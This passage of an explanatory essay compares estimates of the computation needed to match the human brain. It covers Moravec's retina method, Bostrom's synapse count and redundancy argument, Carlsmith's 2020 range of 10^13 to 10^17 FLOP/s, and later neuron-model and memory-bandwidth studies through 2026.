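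Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell, 10,000 to 100,000 times less than these networks use. Scaling up by the same factors as before gives 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s for the whole brain from the convolutional network and 10^17 to 10^20 from the recurrent one. Most of the combined range is above Bostrom's upper figure.

Carlsmith considered these results only weak evidence for such high requirements. He did not know how to scale the networks up to a whole retina, and he had not studied the experiments in depth. He also suspected that the networks do far more arithmetic than their task needs, because their designers chose the size of the input and the layers, and nobody had shown that smaller networks would fail. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images per second, half as much as the salamander network, even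 though it takes in 60 times as many numbers per image and recognises both edges and objects. Carlsmith would also have been somewhat surprised if the functions Moravec left out increased the computation required 10,000-fold or more.

Part of the gap comes from the difference in tasks. A robot needs to locate edges, but these networks have to reproduce the spike patterns of particular cells, including details that may not matter for vision. If edges and motion make up most of the retina's useful output, Moravec's figure is the better guide to what a machine needs to see. Even the networks may fall short of a faithful replacement retina. Their training images were small, black and white, and of only a few kinds, and Baccus's laboratory had not yet tested whether its network reproduced the correlations between cells, which most people in the field consider important.

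### Merkle's retina and Watts's ear

Merkle made a similar retina estimate in 1989, alongside his energy calculation. He also allowed 100 steps per detection, which he counted as "analog adds", but assumed 100 detections per second instead of Moravec's ten. This gave him 10^10 operations per second for the retina. He then scaled this by neuron count, using sources that gave the brain 10^10 to 10^12 neurons, or 100 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. His result for the brain was therefore 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. With the modern count of nearly 10^11 neurons, it would be about 10^13.

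Merkle noted that his estimate agreed well with Moravec's, which was then 10^13. The agreement adds little support because Merkle had read *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for his comments, and the two used nearly the same method. Merkle's higher detection rate also happened to offset his smaller scaling factor.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) reports that Lloyd Watts, an engineer who modelled the brain's hearing pathways, needed about 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person does. Kurzweil assumed that the brain regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons and multiplied by 1,000 to get 10^14, in line with the check from hearing in Bostrom's 2005 postscript. If those regions hold more than 0.1% of the neurons, the total is lower. Kurzweil's result is also less close to Moravec's than it looks, because Kurzweil scaled by neuron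 count, and scaling Moravec's retina figure the same way gives only 10^12.

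## The thousandfold gap and Carlsmith's re-estimate

Bostrom attributed the thousandfold gap between his two figures to redundancy. He thought large pools of neurons often have to fire together because one neuron's signal would be lost in the brain's noise. The synapse-based figure includes the work of every neuron separately, while Moravec's estimate covers only the result the neurons produce together. If redundancy explains the difference, an efficient program could replace a group of about 1,000 neurons using far less computation than it would take to simulate each one.

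Moravec's figure comes from the retina, so the argument also requires the cortex to be at least as redundant. Bostrom saw no reason why it should be less redundant. If anything, he expected it to be more so, because evolution and learning have presumably optimised the retina's basic task of finding edges more than they have optimised higher thought.

He also thought the savings might come too late for the first human-level machine. Programmers can replace a group of neurons only if they know what the group does, and they might not find out until they have built a whole simulated brain. In that case, the first machine would need something closer to 10^17 operations per second.

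### Redundancy or a high firing rate

The two estimates are easier to compare per neuron. In the synapse count, each neuron has 5,000 synapses, and each synapse passes 100 signals per second at 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 million ops. Moravec's figure comes to 1,000 ops per neuron. The ratio is 2,500, which Bostrom reduced to 1,000 by rounding his total down.

Most of that ratio comes from the firing rate and the 5 bits. At 1 Hz and one operation per spike, the corrected count is 5,000 operations per second for each neuron, within a factor of five of Moravec's figure. At Lennie's best estimate of 0.16 Hz, the synapse count gives 800 operations per second for each neuron, slightly less than Moravec's figure. The uncertainty in scaling from the retina to the brain is larger than either difference, so the gap need not reflect any redundancy.

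The brain may still be highly redundant. Carlsmith cites research suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. Digital computers are far less noisy than neurons and might not need so many copies of each signal. Carlsmith thought modelling groups of neurons might need much less computation than his main estimates, and he put this question at the top of his list for further work. However, using fewer variables may not reduce the computation proportionally, because updating each one could take a lot of computation.

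If a thousandfold saving existed, it would apply to the corrected synapse count of 5 × 10^14, not to 10^17. That would give 5 × 10^11 operations per second, far below Bostrom's lower figure.

### Why neither figure is a strict bound

Bostrom accepted that very advanced optimisation might bring the requirement below 10^14, although he doubted that the first human-level machine would need much less. He was more definite about the upper figure, writing that the true value could not be much higher. That claim depends on his bet that simple, standardised units can replace neurons. He thought an intelligent network could work with many different kinds of unit, so the exact behaviour of real neurons would matter little.

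More detailed simulations need far more than 10^17 FLOP/s. Bostrom gives 2 × 10^19 for a whole brain at the Blue Brain project's level of detail, which is correct for 10^10 neurons, but a brain has about 10^11. He may have meant only the neocortex, which has about 2 × 10^10. Scaling by synapses instead gives 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, because the project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons with 10^7 to 10^8 synapses, and a brain has about 5 × 10^14 synapses.

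### Carlsmith's question

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. His examples include solving a complex programming problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists.

Carlsmith compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available to study is made of steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the same job, but not the smallest number that would. There is also no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. For the same reason, Carlsmith did not try to find a number of FLOP/s equivalent to a brain.

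Counting a computer chip's parts can give a badly wrong estimate of its speed. The V100 graphics chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but its actual speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s. An estimate of the brain's computation based on counting synapses could be too high for the same reason, or too low if important processes happen inside the parts.

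### The synapse budget

Carlsmith's main estimate uses the same kind of multiplication as Bostrom's upper figure:

| Input | Bostrom, upper figure | Carlsmith, low | Carlsmith, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 5 × 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cost per spike | 5 bits | 1 FLOP | 100 FLOPs |
| Product per second | 2.5 × 10^17 | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The low estimate of one FLOP per spike covers a single addition. But a real synapse acts over time, as its channels open and close. In a later estimate than the one above, Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for this. Carlsmith raised the allowance to 100 to cover other complications, such as the randomness in whether a synapse releases its chemicals.

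A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses as neurons, but a program may have to update each neuron 1,000 times a second or more, while a synapse receives about one spike a second at most. The two costs can therefore be similar. Carlsmith compared three models of a neuron, scaled up to 10^11 neurons:

- A simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks takes 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain.
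- Izhikevich's spiking model takes 13 FLOPs every millisecond, or about 10^15.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the membrane, takes 120 FLOPs every 0.1 milliseconds, or about 10^17.

He thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was probably more detailed than necessary.

Learning requires more computation, because synapses change with experience. In a Hebbian rule, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two cells it connects, and each update might take 3 to 5 FLOPs. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Some more elaborate models of synapses might multiply it by up to 30. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning but considered it one of his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain might also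 learn by adjusting the channels in its membranes, which far outnumber synapses.

Carlsmith guessed that the brain's other forms of signalling would add little, because most are slower, rarer or less precise. For instance, a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of some signalling chemicals, which then spread to whole groups of cells.

The high estimates for synapses, firing and learning are each 10^17 FLOP/s, for a total of 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith rounded to the nearest power of ten and gave an overall range of 10^13 to 10^17. The range depends heavily on his decision to count spikes, since updating every synapse each millisecond would take at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

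Carlsmith's upper figure matches Bostrom's largely by coincidence. Bostrom assumed that synapses are very active, while Carlsmith assumed that they are fairly quiet but that each spike may need a lot of computation. Bostrom's range spans a factor of 1,000 because he used two methods that gave different results. Carlsmith's spans a factor of 10,000 because of uncertainty within a single method, with a factor of 10 each for the number of synapses and the firing rate, and a factor of 100 for the computation per spike. His lower figure does not depend on redundancy, since it still includes computation for every neuron and synapse.

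### Other methods and the verdict

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the visual cortex, under the heading "Making up some numbers". An image classifier that processes ten pictures a second needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, he supposed that matching human performance would take 100 times as much computation and that classifying images uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. Scaling by the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons then gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. With other assumptions, he got results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He took this as weak evidence that his main range was not far too low.

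A third method uses the brain's energy supply. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace each operation, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s must be enough to match the brain. Neither assumption is certain. But one spike in the cortex releases at least 10^10 times the minimum heat, which suggests that the brain operates far below this limit.

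The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information, then assumes that their computing speeds differ by a similar ratio. A comparison with the V100 gives 10^14 FLOP/s or less, while AI Impacts' comparison with supercomputers gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith had not checked these estimates closely and gave them little weight.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. These are personal judgements on a question neuroscientists have not settled. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, also warned that the experts he spoke to may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

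### The cost of more detail

Sandberg and Bostrom had published higher estimates in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. An emulation reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour, so it may need details that a machine built only to match human performance can omit. The roadmap's estimates include 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^25 for a model that includes the brain's metabolic chemistry, and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, participants tended to place the necessary detail between the spiking network and the metabolic model. The low end of that range, 10^18, is ten times Bostrom's upper figure of 1998. Carlsmith noted that the participants were probably not typical of the field.

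The strongest evidence for a very high requirement came from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one large cortical cell, millisecond by millisecond. An accurate match took five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules that make a cell's response to one input depend strongly on its other inputs. When the researchers removed these receptors from the cell model, one hidden layer was enough.

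Carlsmith used an earlier version of the study and calculated that its seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate per neuron, 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He did not give this estimate much weight, partly because a smaller network might do the same job.

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a unit with a set of slowly fading memories, loosely based on how a real neuron combines its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues had needed about 10 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, to predict the cell's spikes accurately. The new unit reached the same standard with 53,000, and a version that first adds up inputs on separate branches needed 8,000.

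If a program uses each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, 10 million parameters take 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which agrees with Carlsmith's figure. At that rate, 8,000 parameters take 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Even this is probably too high, because about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with few synapses. The 19 billion neurons of the cortex alone would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, only slightly above the range that Carlsmith favoured.

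Spieler and colleagues still needed 10 to 20 memory units for accurate predictions, and a simpler way of combining inputs made the results much worse. Real neurons may therefore do considerably more than add up their inputs. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) studied whether a machine needs this complexity. They built networks from similar units and trained them to add spoken digits and to predict text one character at a time.

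For a fixed number of parameters, networks of moderately complex units did best. When the researchers quadrupled the parameters for the text task, the best design went from 512 units with 15 memories each to 1,024 units with 25 each. Adding more units brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attributed partly to overlap between the units' signals. Complex neurons may therefore be a good use of limited resources, but a designer can trade some of their complexity for more units.

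### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates do not agree any better. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They considered simulations with very simple spiking neurons and with a five-part Hodgkin–Huxley model of each neuron. Simulating a human brain either way would need a large cluster of chips, but no more than the largest AI systems provide. They cite xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 chips had a theoretical speed of about 10^20 FLOP/s at low precision. Computing synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the requirement by several orders of magnitude. Neither simulation could form new long-term memories.

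*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The lower end is the product of 86 billion neurons, 1,000 operations and a rate of 1,000 Hz. A neuron would reach that rate only if it fired again as soon as it recovered from each spike, so the result is a theoretical peak. At an average of 1 Hz, the same calculation would give about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

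Two papers from 2026 each use a single figure for convenience, rather than as independent evidence about the brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 as a unit of comparison, but gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17 and notes that the question has "no canonical answer".

### Memory and bandwidth

Bostrom's argument that speed would be a bigger obstacle than memory depended on the same 100 Hz firing rate as his upper figure. At 1 Hz, a synapse needs only about one operation per second for each byte it stores, so memory matters about 100 times as much relative to speed as he thought. He considered that efficient programs might make memory the tighter limit, but expected them to save enough memory to compensate.

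Computers also now have far less than the one byte of memory per operation per second that he assumed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times the memory, which gives it about 0.003 bytes for each FLOP/s. At that ratio, a computer with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would have 3 × 10^12 bytes, too little to store even 10^14 synapses at one byte each.

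Computers are also limited by how fast they can move data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. They consider memory capacity and the connections between chips the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains.

Carlsmith's estimates assume that a computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy, and he warned against using them to judge whether a particular machine could match a brain. A V100 matches Bostrom's lower figure for speed but has about 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s.
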